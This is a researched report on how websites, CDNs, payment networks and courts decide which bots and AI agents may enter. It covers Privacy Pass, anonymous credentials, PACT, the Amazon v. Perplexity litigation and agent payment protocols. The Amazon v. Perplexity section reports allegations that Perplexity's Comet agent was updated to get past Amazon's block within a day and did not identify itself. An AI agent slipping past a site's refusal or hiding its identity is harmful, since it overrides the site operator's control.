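Device makers can build a secret key into a phone or computer, where its owner can't extract it, and use the key to sign statements, called attestations, about the machine and its software. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. When a site requests a token, Apple confirms that the request comes from a genuine Apple device with an account in good standing, and a separate company such as Cloudflare or Fastly signs the token. The token shows the site that an approved device is visiting, but not which one. Each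 device gets a limited supply, so one iPhone can't supply tokens for millions of visits.

Apple knows the device and the signing company knows the site, so the two could track people if they shared this information. Mozilla (2026) thinks this makes the design unsuitable for an open system, where anybody could play either role.

Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal would have gone further by having a third party, the attester, tell the site which device, operating system and browser the visitor was using. Google's engineers hoped sites could use this information to catch bots and cheats and to check that people were really seeing advertisements.

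The browser makers Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In Mozilla's view, users would have lost control to the attester, which would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and to the site, which would decide which browsers were. A new browser would have no users at first, so a bank would have no reason to add it to its list, and few people would switch to a browser that couldn't open their bank's website. Someone running a home-made version of Android, or an old laptop without the right chip, would have the same trouble.

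Google's engineers had considered making browsers withhold the attestation on a small share of visits, so that sites couldn't depend on it. That might have helped, but the question was still open when Google dropped the proposal. In November 2023 the Chrome team said it had heard the feedback and was no longer considering the proposal. Google didn't say which objection had persuaded it. The team turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

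Attestation also reveals little about what a visitor will do. A fraudster with a rack of genuine phones passes the test, and so does an agent operating a genuine phone. Private Access Tokens limit abuse mainly because phones cost money. Mozilla's engineers concluded that a limit on requests works only if it depends on something scarce, and that hardware is just one option. A phone number, a paid subscription or an account maintained for years would also work, and no device maker controls all of those.

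### Choose two of three

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) presents the difficulty as a trilemma. A system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

Today's web is decentralised and anonymous. Anyone can write a client and nobody has to give a name, so a blocked visitor can start again. Account logins are decentralised and accountable, because each site can ban a user but has to know who that user is. Cloudflare puts "Log in with" buttons in this group, although a few companies run most of them, which makes them less decentralised. A system that is both anonymous and accountable needs somebody to set and enforce rules for approving visitors. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves both for the same party. The closest precedent it offers is the web's certificate system, though a site with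 a certificate is hardly anonymous.

One part of the trilemma is a strict limit. If visitors can get new identities for nothing, and nobody can connect the new ones with the old, then no penalty can affect them. But a decentralised system doesn't have to hand out identities for nothing. Suppose a fresh approval costs k to obtain and brings X requests before the site cuts it off. Each abusive request then costs

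k / X

If an approval costs $2 and allows 100 requests, each request costs two cents. That would deter a thief who gains an average of a tenth of a cent from each stolen password he tries, but not a tout who makes $50 on a concert ticket.

Accountability in this sense is a price, so a system can have more or less of it. It doesn't require a single issuer. Fifty organisations could grant approvals, as long as the cheapest approval a site accepts still costs $2. Somebody has to exclude issuers that approve everyone, but each site could do this itself. So the trilemma describes current systems better than it describes what is possible. Cloudflare's own engineers don't seem to consider the trilemma unavoidable, because they call decentralisation mandatory for the open web and are trying to achieve the other two properties as well, though they admit they don't yet fully know how.

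### How Privacy Pass works

Most of these attempts build on Privacy Pass, which engineers developed around 2018 so that people using Tor, an anonymity network, would see fewer of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It has four roles. The client is the visitor's browser or agent. An attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a puzzle. An issuer that trusts the attester signs tokens for the client, and the site accepts tokens from issuers it trusts. One organisation can play more than one role.

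The issuer must not be able to recognise its tokens later, or it could track people across the web. One solution is a blind signature. In a toy version, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

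1. The client picks a token, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33, and sends the issuer 7.
2. The issuer signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, it returns 28.
3. The client divides by its blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. The site receives 5 and 14. It cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, and so it accepts the token.

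The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site has seen only 5 and 14. They can't link the two pairs by comparing records, because a suitable blinding number could have turned almost any other token into the same 7. In practice, keys have more than 600 digits, and clients hash the token first.

Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide users' IP addresses from the sites they visit. Apple, Google's Chrome team and the search engine Kagi also use Privacy Pass. But Mozilla notes that these systems work partly because a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

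The tokens have three limits that matter for agents. First, each token works once, so an agent that makes 10,000 visits needs 10,000 tokens. Second, a site can't withdraw tokens that a client already holds. If an agent has 100 and starts misbehaving after the second, it can still use the other 98. Third, new issuers can't trace abuse, because the tokens are untraceable by design. If a university library begins to issue tokens to its members and a site finds that some came from abusers, the library can't find out which members were responsible. This makes it hard for the library to improve its checks and earn a better reputation.

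Newer designs deal with the first two limits. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a client can use up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. Anonymous Credit Tokens go further by storing a hidden balance. The client hands in its credential with each request and gets an updated one back, and the site can cut off an abuser by withholding the new one. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring this method to limit AI agents' requests.

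### Anonymous Bot Authentication

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies these tools to agents. The proposal, published in July, puts into practice the approach Rescorla had argued for in Montréal, which is to limit traffic without identifying bots. It calls an issuer an "anchor" and the party that checks credentials for a site a "moderator", which may be the site itself.

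1. The agent's operator registers with an issuer. The issuer applies its own policy, for example that the operator must be a registered company or own a domain name, and signs an endorsement.
2. When the agent reaches a new site, it sends the moderator a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the moderator that the agent holds a valid endorsement from that issuer, without showing the endorsement.
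3. The proof includes a marker, which the draft calls a nullifier. The agent's software computes it from the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current time window. It comes out the same each time the agent registers with that moderator in that window, so the moderator can spot a second attempt.
4. The moderator issues a credential with a usage limit, and the agent shows it with its later requests.

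Zero-knowledge proofs of this general kind are slow and bulky, so the agent makes one only when it needs a new credential. The moderator can set different limits for different issuers but not for individual agents, because it can't tell apart the agents that one issuer has approved.

Rescorla and Barnes go through the uses that Nottingham had listed and accept that their system serves only some of them:

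| What a site wants to do | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Hold each agent to a number of requests | Yes |
| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as working for a non-profit | Yes, if an issuer checks the condition |
| Show agents different pages from people | Perhaps, depending on whether the same issuers approve both |
| Block or favour one particular agent | No |
| Audit one agent's behaviour over time | No |
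| Recognise a service that the site has hired | No |

They consider the last three omissions intentional. If Consumer Reports sent an agent to check a shop's prices, the shop couldn't single it out. But the shop might still show better prices to every agent with a bot credential, which would spoil the test equally. To prevent that, people and agents would have to share issuers, and the agent would have to hide which issuer had approved it.

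### Two agents and a limit of 100

Suppose one issuer has approved two agents, Alice and Bob, and a site allows each agent 100 requests a day. In the morning, both prove they have an endorsement. The site records a different marker for each and gives each a credential. Alice makes 60 requests. Bob makes 100, and the site refuses his next 40 because his credential is used up.

Bob then asks for a second credential. His new proof looks nothing like the first, but it contains the same marker, so the site refuses. At midnight the time window changes, and both agents produce new markers that the site can't match with yesterday's. Each gets another 100 requests, so Bob can make 700 a week.

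The site recorded 200 attempts and admitted 160. It doesn't know which of the 160 came from the same agent. With only two agents, though, it can infer that one probably used its full allowance and the other made about 60 requests. With 2,000 agents, it could infer very little from the same arithmetic, so anonymity depends on there being many agents. It also depends on nothing else identifying them. If Bob always calls from the same IP address, the site can recognise him by that.

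Suppose an admitted agent tries a stolen password. If the site notices immediately and uses Anonymous Credit Tokens, it can keep the agent's credential, which locks the agent out until midnight, without ever learning who it was. If the site finds the attempt in its logs the following week, it can do almost nothing. It can complain to the issuer, but the issuer can't tell which agent was responsible either.

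That makes agents' behaviour harder to investigate. In the Medicare breach, the portal's staff could at most have learned from an anonymous credential which issuer had approved the agent, not that it was OpenAI's. Anonymous credentials suit sites whose main problem is load, but are a poor fit for systems where a single request can do serious damage.

Rescorla and Barnes point out other weaknesses. If registration takes little money or effort, a bot can register many times with the issuer. Two agents that visit different sites can share their credentials, so that each can use both allowances on its own site. A dishonest issuer could also recognise agents by using a different signing key for each one, unless the agents check that everybody sees the same keys. Rescorla and Barnes warn that the design has not yet had much security analysis.

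### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a larger project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It would let a site that already recognizes a visitor vouch for that visitor to other sites. Apple, the one company with a large attestation system for the web, was not among the partners.

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* gives the example of a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses. Many sites block these addresses because some users are abusive. Under PACT, the VPN company could give each paying subscriber endorsements. When a subscriber first visited a newspaper's site, her browser would exchange an endorsement for a credential from the newspaper's moderator. The newspaper could then limit only her instead of everyone who shared her address.

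An ordinary token would show the newspaper which issuer had signed it. A token from a patients' forum would suggest that its holder was ill, and a person's collection of issuers could identify them. PACT therefore also hides the issuer, and the browser proves only that its endorsement came from one of the issuers on the moderator's list. Each credential contains a balance that the moderator can raise after good behaviour or lower after bad behaviour without seeing it. Mozilla's stated goal is for a site to learn close to a single bit of information, namely whether the visitor is within the limit.

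An AI agent could take part in two ways. It could carry its user's credential, but then the user would be penalized for the agent's mistakes. If the agent got stuck and reloaded a ticket page 300 times, the user might lose access for the evening. Or the agent's operator could act as an issuer and vouch for its own agents, and each site would decide whether to accept that issuer.

The first arrangement contradicts the announcement's claim that the tokens would help to prove that "a human is in the loop". Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, write that the credential alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using it. At best, it is evidence that some issuer once approved of somebody. That is enough to limit load, but site operators who took the announcement literally might rely on the tokens to keep agents out.

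CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) raises three doubts. Nobody has defined the "strong knowledge of personhood" that the announcement expects from issuers. Browsers would still leak other details that sites can use for tracking, so the claim that users give up no privacy is exaggerated. The tokens could also become a barrier, forcing visitors or software makers to negotiate with publishers to be recognised as worth admitting. Technical discussions by Google's and Mozilla's developers suggest that they don't intend to exclude particular hardware or browsers, but the criteria could still do so.

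Another danger is a market in endorsements. If an endorsement gets a bot past many sites' defences, people will open accounts to collect and sell endorsements. An issuer could respond by demanding stronger proof from its users, and the most convenient proof is a phone that its manufacturer vouches for. PACT could then end up depending on the attestation it was meant to replace.

So far the partners have published designs. Schlesinger (2026) reported on 8 May that workshop participants had agreed to seek wider comment at the IETF's summer meeting in Vienna. The architecture document, written by engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, followed on 6 July, along with drafts on the cryptography and on carrying the tokens in web requests (*MoLE HTTP Transport* (2026)). The IETF has opened a mailing list for the subject, a much smaller step than forming a working group. At the end of July,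 Manic (2026) told site owners in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that they could not use PACT yet. In late August the architecture was still an individual proposal, and the announcement had given no launch date.

Schlesinger and colleagues require users' anonymity, but not the protection against forgery, to withstand a future quantum computer, for the same reason that HTTPS needs new key exchange before new signatures. Some older tools already meet the anonymity requirement. A quantum computer could forge blind signatures like the one above but couldn't trace them, because the issuer never received the information needed to do so. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) discussed the quantum threat to such protocols in November, a month before the American warnings about existing cryptography.

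### The power that anonymity leaves in place

Anonymity prevents a site from turning away one agent that it dislikes, but an issuer can still refuse to approve that agent. If all the issuers that shops accept made their members promise not to compare prices, Consumer Reports would be shut out before any cryptography took place.

Sites have the other half of the power, because they choose which issuers to accept. Most will probably leave that choice to a moderator, much as they leave lists of approved agents to someone else. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that moderators benefit from scale. A moderator that covers many sites sees more behaviour, and its decisions to cut off an abuser have more effect. Under PACT, one moderator can apply a single credential to all the sites it serves, so bad behaviour on one of them reduces access to the rest. If Cloudflare acted as moderator for most of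 its customers, a mistaken penalty could reduce a visitor's access to a large number of sites.

Such a visitor would also find it harder to appeal than a distrusted CA or a rejected bot operator. A PACT moderator can't look up what an anonymous visitor did because it can't connect the visitor's requests to each other. The moderator could offer a new credential, but an abuser would ask for one too.

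Browser makers would gain some power as well. A small issuer endangers its users' privacy, since a credential that only 40 people could hold narrows its holder down to one of those 40. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore suggest that browsers might refuse to use an issuer's endorsements until enough people have them. This is a sensible precaution, but it creates a minimum size for new issuers and lets the browser maker set it. Hiding the issuer adds safety here only when the moderator's list of issuers is long, since a list with one name reveals which issuer the user has.

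### How many issuers?

Rescorla and Barnes think agents would be best off if a small number of credentials worked nearly everywhere. The simplest way to achieve that is to have few issuers. They think the worst outcome would be for agents to constantly meet sites that demand a credential from another issuer. The operator of a crawler that visits a million sites can't negotiate with thousands of organisations, and a hobbyist can't manage even ten.

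With few issuers, though, each refusal matters more, because a rejected agent has fewer others to try than it would with 50. An agent that three dominant issuers reject may have no workable alternative, much as a CA can't survive exclusion from one major root store.

Abusers can try the next one too. Schlesinger and colleagues note that someone with E endorsements who can make X requests on each before losing it can make X × E requests in total. If a site accepts 20 issuers and allows 100 requests per credential, an abuser who qualifies with all of them gets 2,000 requests. To limit that abuser to 100, the site would have to allow only five requests per credential, so an honest agent with a single endorsement would also get only five.

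Hiding the issuer makes this worse in one respect, because a moderator that doesn't know who vouched for a visitor can't give a larger allowance to those from careful issuers. Mozilla therefore expects starting allowances to be only as large as the weakest issuer on the list justifies. Web certificates had the same weakness in DigiNotar's time. PACT reduces the problem by letting allowances grow. An honest agent might start with five requests and earn hundreds through good behaviour, but an agent that visits each site only once would stay at five.

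Moderators also need a way to identify bad issuers without identifying their users. Mozilla proposes counting reports about each issuer with a method that splits every report between two organisations. To add 1 to an issuer's total, a browser might send 17 to one organisation and −16 to the other. Neither number reveals the report on its own, but adding up all the numbers from both organisations gives the correct total. A site could then learn that an issuer accounted for 10% of its visitors and 60% of its abuse, and drop that issuer. The system would be the counterpart of Certificate Transparency and would give new issuers a way to prove themselves. Mozilla warns that without such information sites will stick to familiar issuers, which could create new gatekeepers. The section on this feedback in the July architecture document contains only a note to write it later.

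Rescorla and Barnes suggest that many issuers could also follow one common policy, as CAs do under the Baseline Requirements. Agents could then choose among competing issuers and still have a credential that worked widely. The common policy for certificates, however, came to constrain CAs only because browser makers could remove those that broke it. Rescorla and Barnes don't say who would enforce a policy on the issuers of agents' credentials. A CDN that filtered visitors for millions of sites would be an obvious candidate, and they note that such a company might also run its own issuer.

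Cloudflare acknowledges that if visitors can prove things about themselves, sites may begin to require that proof. A site might first ask for proof of a solved puzzle and later insist on an Apple or Google account. In its April article, Cloudflare therefore says any new method must let anyone, anywhere in the world, build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. It adds that "we should stop" if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

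Web Environment Integrity would have failed this test if sites had come to depend on it. Private Access Tokens pass as long as people without Apple devices can solve a puzzle instead. PACT is supposed to pass for the same reason, since a visitor with no endorsement would face a CAPTCHA or a login, as today. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If sites drop the puzzles as useless, someone with a home-made browser and no endorsement would have to create an account, and so give up anonymity, to get in.

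## Marketplaces, payment networks, courts and regulators decide who may send agents, 2025 to 2026

An online shop may refuse a shopper's agent even when she has logged in to her own account and the shop knows who she is. Amazon refuses several agents and does not need a CDN to do so. Its lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent raised the question of whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused the agent, a question American courts had barely considered.

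### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and works much like Chrome, but it has an optional agent, the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy batteries on Amazon:

1. The browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers return instructions for navigating the site.
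4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's user-agent string after the first block. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Amazon also added crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to the list of unwelcome bots in its robots.txt file.

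In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop. Amazon sued in November, alleging that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025), while Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

The dispute was largely about identification. Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string that showed when the Assistant was active. Amazon could then have used that string to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had nothing to gain by complying. Site operators who want agents to identify themselves honestly have to admit at least some of the agents that do.

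Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. It made a similar claim under a California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out until the case ended.

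An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts on one page. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords. In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, applied similar reasoning to Comet. She found strong evidence that it had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and granted the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, called her order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. The courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr,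 2026).

### What the appeals court decided

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly; they received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back. That exchange alone did not amount to entering Amazon's system, which the user entered with the Assistant's help.

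The court did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal, because it had already concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. The introduction to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is too broad in saying that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. Smith limited the holding to the facts before him and left open whether Perplexity might, on other evidence, control the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's computers.

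The limit matters a great deal for agents that run in the cloud. When ChatGPT agent operates a browser on OpenAI's machines, those machines do contact the website, so a court could find that OpenAI had entered it. Cloud agents are also the easiest to identify, because the operator can keep the signing key on its own servers. The agents that can most easily sign their requests may therefore have less legal protection than agents that run unidentified inside a customer's browser.

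Two other parts of the opinion help independent developers. Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, and he doubted that Congress intended this. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but users had chosen to rely on it. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks that other researchers had described, and his one example from a shopping site did not involve Amazon.

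The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) had warned the court that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. The ruling reduces that risk for tools that run in a researcher's own browser, but it helps less when a newspaper collects prices with a crawler on its own servers.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it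 may have the different evidence that Smith said could change the answer.

As of December 2026, the amended complaint is the latest reported step, and there is no injunction against Comet and no final judgment. Smith expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service and did not rule out tort claims, such as interference with somebody else's contract. Since customers are the ones who access the store, Amazon's simplest contractual remedy is against them. It could close the account of anyone who uses a forbidden agent, but that would punish its own customers.

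### Blocking without a judge

Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, without a court order after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a message that an unauthorised agent was violating its conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

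According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' passwords and ignored the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without being able to see them. If that is right, it answers only the complaint about passwords.

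The food delivery comparison fits some agents better than others. A delivery app puts a restaurant on its own menu and handles the order, while someone who asks a browser to find the cheapest batteries may be doing only what they would otherwise do by hand. But a shop has to deal with the results if an agent orders the wrong thing, and 20 returned parcels cost it money whether a person or an agent ordered them.

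### How payment networks check agents

An agent that reaches the checkout also has to pay. Visa and Mastercard, which once required online merchants to use HTTPS, now also offer to tell merchants which agents are genuine.

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 and developed it with Cloudflare. It uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth. Suppose an agent is buying running shoes for $80:

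1. The agent's developer applies to Visa. If Visa approves the agent, it puts the agent's public key in a directory that Visa runs.
2. The agent visits the shop and signs its request. A tag in the signature tells the shop whether the agent is browsing or paying.
3. The shop, or its CDN, gets the key from Visa's directory and checks the signature.
4. The agent can also send signed information about the customer, such as a hash of her email address. The shop can compare this with its own records and recognise her without making her log in.
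5. At the checkout the agent sends signed payment information, for example an encrypted token that stands in for the card number. This carries the same nonce, or random string, as the signed request, which ties the two together.
6. The shop submits the payment, and the customer's bank approves or declines it as usual.

Because the key comes from Visa's directory instead of the operator's own domain, a valid signature also shows that Visa approved the agent. It doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase, so Visa relies on separate payment instructions that the cardholder has authorised.

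Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, puts more of the control in the payment token. Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token tied to that agent and to the cardholder's consent, so a thief can't simply use it in another agent. Mastercard, too, has worked with Cloudflare on signed requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, focuses on proving what the customer agreed to. If she is present, she signs a "mandate" that lists the shoes and the price. If she won't be, she signs one beforehand with conditions, such as running shoes in her size for less than $90. The agent can then be held to the mandate, and the shop has evidence if she later denies the purchase. Google's protocol works with cards and other payment methods and doesn't depend on one network's directory, but its early design relies on participants keeping lists of the agents and companies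 they trust.

| Scheme | Who enrols an agent | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa, by withdrawing the agent's key |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard, by ending the registration or the token |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Companies that keep their own lists of trusted agents | Each company, from its own list |

Merchants can still refuse an agent that a payment network has approved, and an unapproved agent can still type in a card number if the merchant lets it reach the checkout.

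The networks have a proven way to change that, which is to shift liability for fraud. In October 2015 they made American merchants without chip-card readers liable for some counterfeit-card fraud that banks had previously paid for, though no law required the readers. If the networks did the same for purchases by unapproved agents, a shop that admitted a hobbyist's agent would take on the risk of fraud, and many shops would probably turn the agent away.

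### Scores and prices

Google also sorts visitors with reCAPTCHA, a service best known for puzzles about traffic lights. Since 2018, reCAPTCHA has also been able to give each visitor a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle. A low score suggests a bot, and the site decides how to respond. Google has extended reCAPTCHA to score agents. All agents are bots, so the site needs an estimate of whether a particular agent is likely to cause harm.

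A score is more flexible than a list. A shop could let an agent with a score of 0.5 look at products but require 0.9 to place an order. However, like the family whose mail Gmail sends to spam, a developer whose agent scores 0.4 can't tell which behaviour to change unless Google explains the score.

Sites can also charge crawlers through "pay per crawl", a system Cloudflare introduced in July 2025 that lets a site set a price for each request. If a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, the server returns code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. The crawler can then try again with a header that accepts the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. The crawler has to register and sign its requests so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill. In August 2026 Cloudflare expanded this business with wallets for agents.

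Paid access gives a site some reason to admit agents that don't view its ads, and it makes abuse more expensive. At a tenth of a cent per page, someone who reads 200 pages through an agent pays 20 cents, while a university that wants ten million pages for a study pays $10,000. That would be a significant expense for most research projects, but not for an AI company. Sites can exempt researchers, but they then need to know who is asking.

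### Verifiers with products of their own

Amazon has shopping agents too. Futurism points out that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began as Amazon was rolling out Buy for Me, which can buy branded items for customers from other companies' sites. In January 2026 independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for Buy for Me without asking them. Amazon replied that the service helped small businesses find customers and that any retailer could opt out by email. This resembles what Amazon objects to in Muse. One difference is that Amazon let the retailers leave on request, whereas Meta declined Amazon's request.

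Perplexity says that Amazon's real concern is advertising. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sponsored products in search results, which an agent looking for the cheapest batteries may ignore. This gives Amazon a motive to exclude agents, but doesn't show that it acted on that motive. Amazon says that outside agents give customers a worse experience, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that he expected to work with some of them over time. Neither company is a neutral judge of what shoppers need, since Amazon sells the advertising and Perplexity sells the agent that Amazon wants to exclude.

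Google scores visitors, writes a payment protocol, makes the leading browser and sells both advertising and AI agents. The best-documented problem concerns its crawler. Google has used pages fetched for its search engine in AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. For a long time publishers could keep their text out of these answers only by also restricting how it appeared in ordinary search. Google says that AI Overviews are part of search. But publishers can block a rival AI company's crawler without losing search traffic, so they have much less freedom to refuse Google.

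Cloudflare has a similar conflict of interest because it runs both a cloud browser and a list of approved agents. Visa and Mastercard have less reason to favour one shopping agent over another, but they would lose fees if agents switched from cards to other payment methods.

### Competition authorities

Regulators have so far dealt with parts of this problem. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose rules on it. The designation covers AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers without leaving search. Cloudflare wanted it to go further by making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI answers. Separate crawlers would give site owners a control they could enforce themselves, and would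 also make the controls Cloudflare sells more valuable.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on certain large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One duty requires the maker of a designated operating system to let rivals use the same features as its own services. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requires of Google when other companies' AI services want the Android features that Gemini uses. The duty could help someone who wants an agent other than Gemini to operate her phone. It doesn't clearly help that agent buy things on Amazon, because it concerns operating systems and assistants, not shops. The Act also gives users a right to continuous access to their data on designated platforms, including through a third party they authorise. An agent might use that right to read a customer's order history, but not to place an order.

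Ordinary competition law covers more kinds of business. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar general-purpose AI assistants from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant there. Meta said that rivals' chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to serve their customers. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in December, and in February the European Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures. Meta has also been on the other side of this argument, because Amazon excluded Meta's assistant.

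The United States has no comparable rule. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for several products, including Gemini. His order helps rival AI companies reach users but does not govern which agents websites admit. The ACCESS Act, which senators first introduced in 2019 but Congress did not pass, came closer. It would have required large communications platforms to deal with third parties that users appointed to manage their accounts. Those third parties would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and a platform could have refused any that failed to register or repeatedly enabled fraud. The bill covered social networks and messaging, not shops, but it is a useful model because a public body would have run the register.

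### When security justifies shutting out a rival

A dominant company can have a real security reason for a rule that also hurts its competitors. The EU's Court of Justice set out how to judge such a claim in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars, and in 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying it had no template for that type of app, building one would take resources, and there were security concerns. Google Maps, which already worked with Android Auto, could also show drivers where to charge. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the law.

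The Court held that a dominant company may be abusing its position if it refuses to let an app work with a platform that it has opened to other companies, even if the app is viable without the platform. The company can justify a refusal by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. If the only obstacle is the lack of a template, the company must build one within a reasonable time, provided it can do so safely, and it may charge an appropriate price.

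Applied to agents, this would make a blanket refusal hard to defend. A dominant marketplace that blocked every outside agent because some store passwords carelessly would have to explain why it also excluded an agent that signs its requests and never handles a password. It could instead demand identification, limit the number of orders or charge for the extra work, each of which would address part of the danger while leaving rivals in business.

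It is less certain that the ruling applies to a store like Amazon's. Google had already opened Android Auto to other companies' apps, while Amazon has opened its store to outside sellers but not to outside shopping agents. Anyone relying on the ruling would also have to prove that Amazon was dominant in the relevant market.

American courts are more willing to accept such refusals. When Epic Games challenged Apple's control over iPhone apps, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that protecting users' security and privacy was a legitimate reason for Apple's restrictions. Epic then had to show that Apple could achieve the same protection by less restrictive means, and it failed to do so. In the European case, Google had to justify its refusal. An agent developer suing in the United States might have to prove that a safer form of access would work, even though the marketplace would hold most of the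 data needed to test it.

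## What agents meet on the web, measured in autumn 2026

Amazon told Muse's users why it was blocking their agent, but most sites that refuse an agent return only an error code. To find out how common refusals are, Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages under different names from thousands of popular sites in October 2026 and compared the results (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Cloaking means showing different visitors different pages at the same address. Spammers have long used it to show search engines one text and readers another. A reader who clicked through from a search engine could still see the real page, but someone who relies on an agent may read only the agent's answer.

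### One visitor under many names

Two copies of a page often differ for innocent reasons, such as a new headline or advertisement. When Chen and colleagues compared two ordinary Chrome visits, the text differed on 7.2% of sites, nearly as many as when they compared Chrome with a declared AI agent. They therefore measured how much each page changed on its own:

1. Their program fetched the page as Chrome.
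2. Over the next minute or two, it fetched the page as 15 other visitors in random order, with another Chrome visit somewhere among them.
3. It fetched the page as Chrome one last time.
4. It counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits worked and the other visitor got an error, a block page or no answer within 25 seconds.
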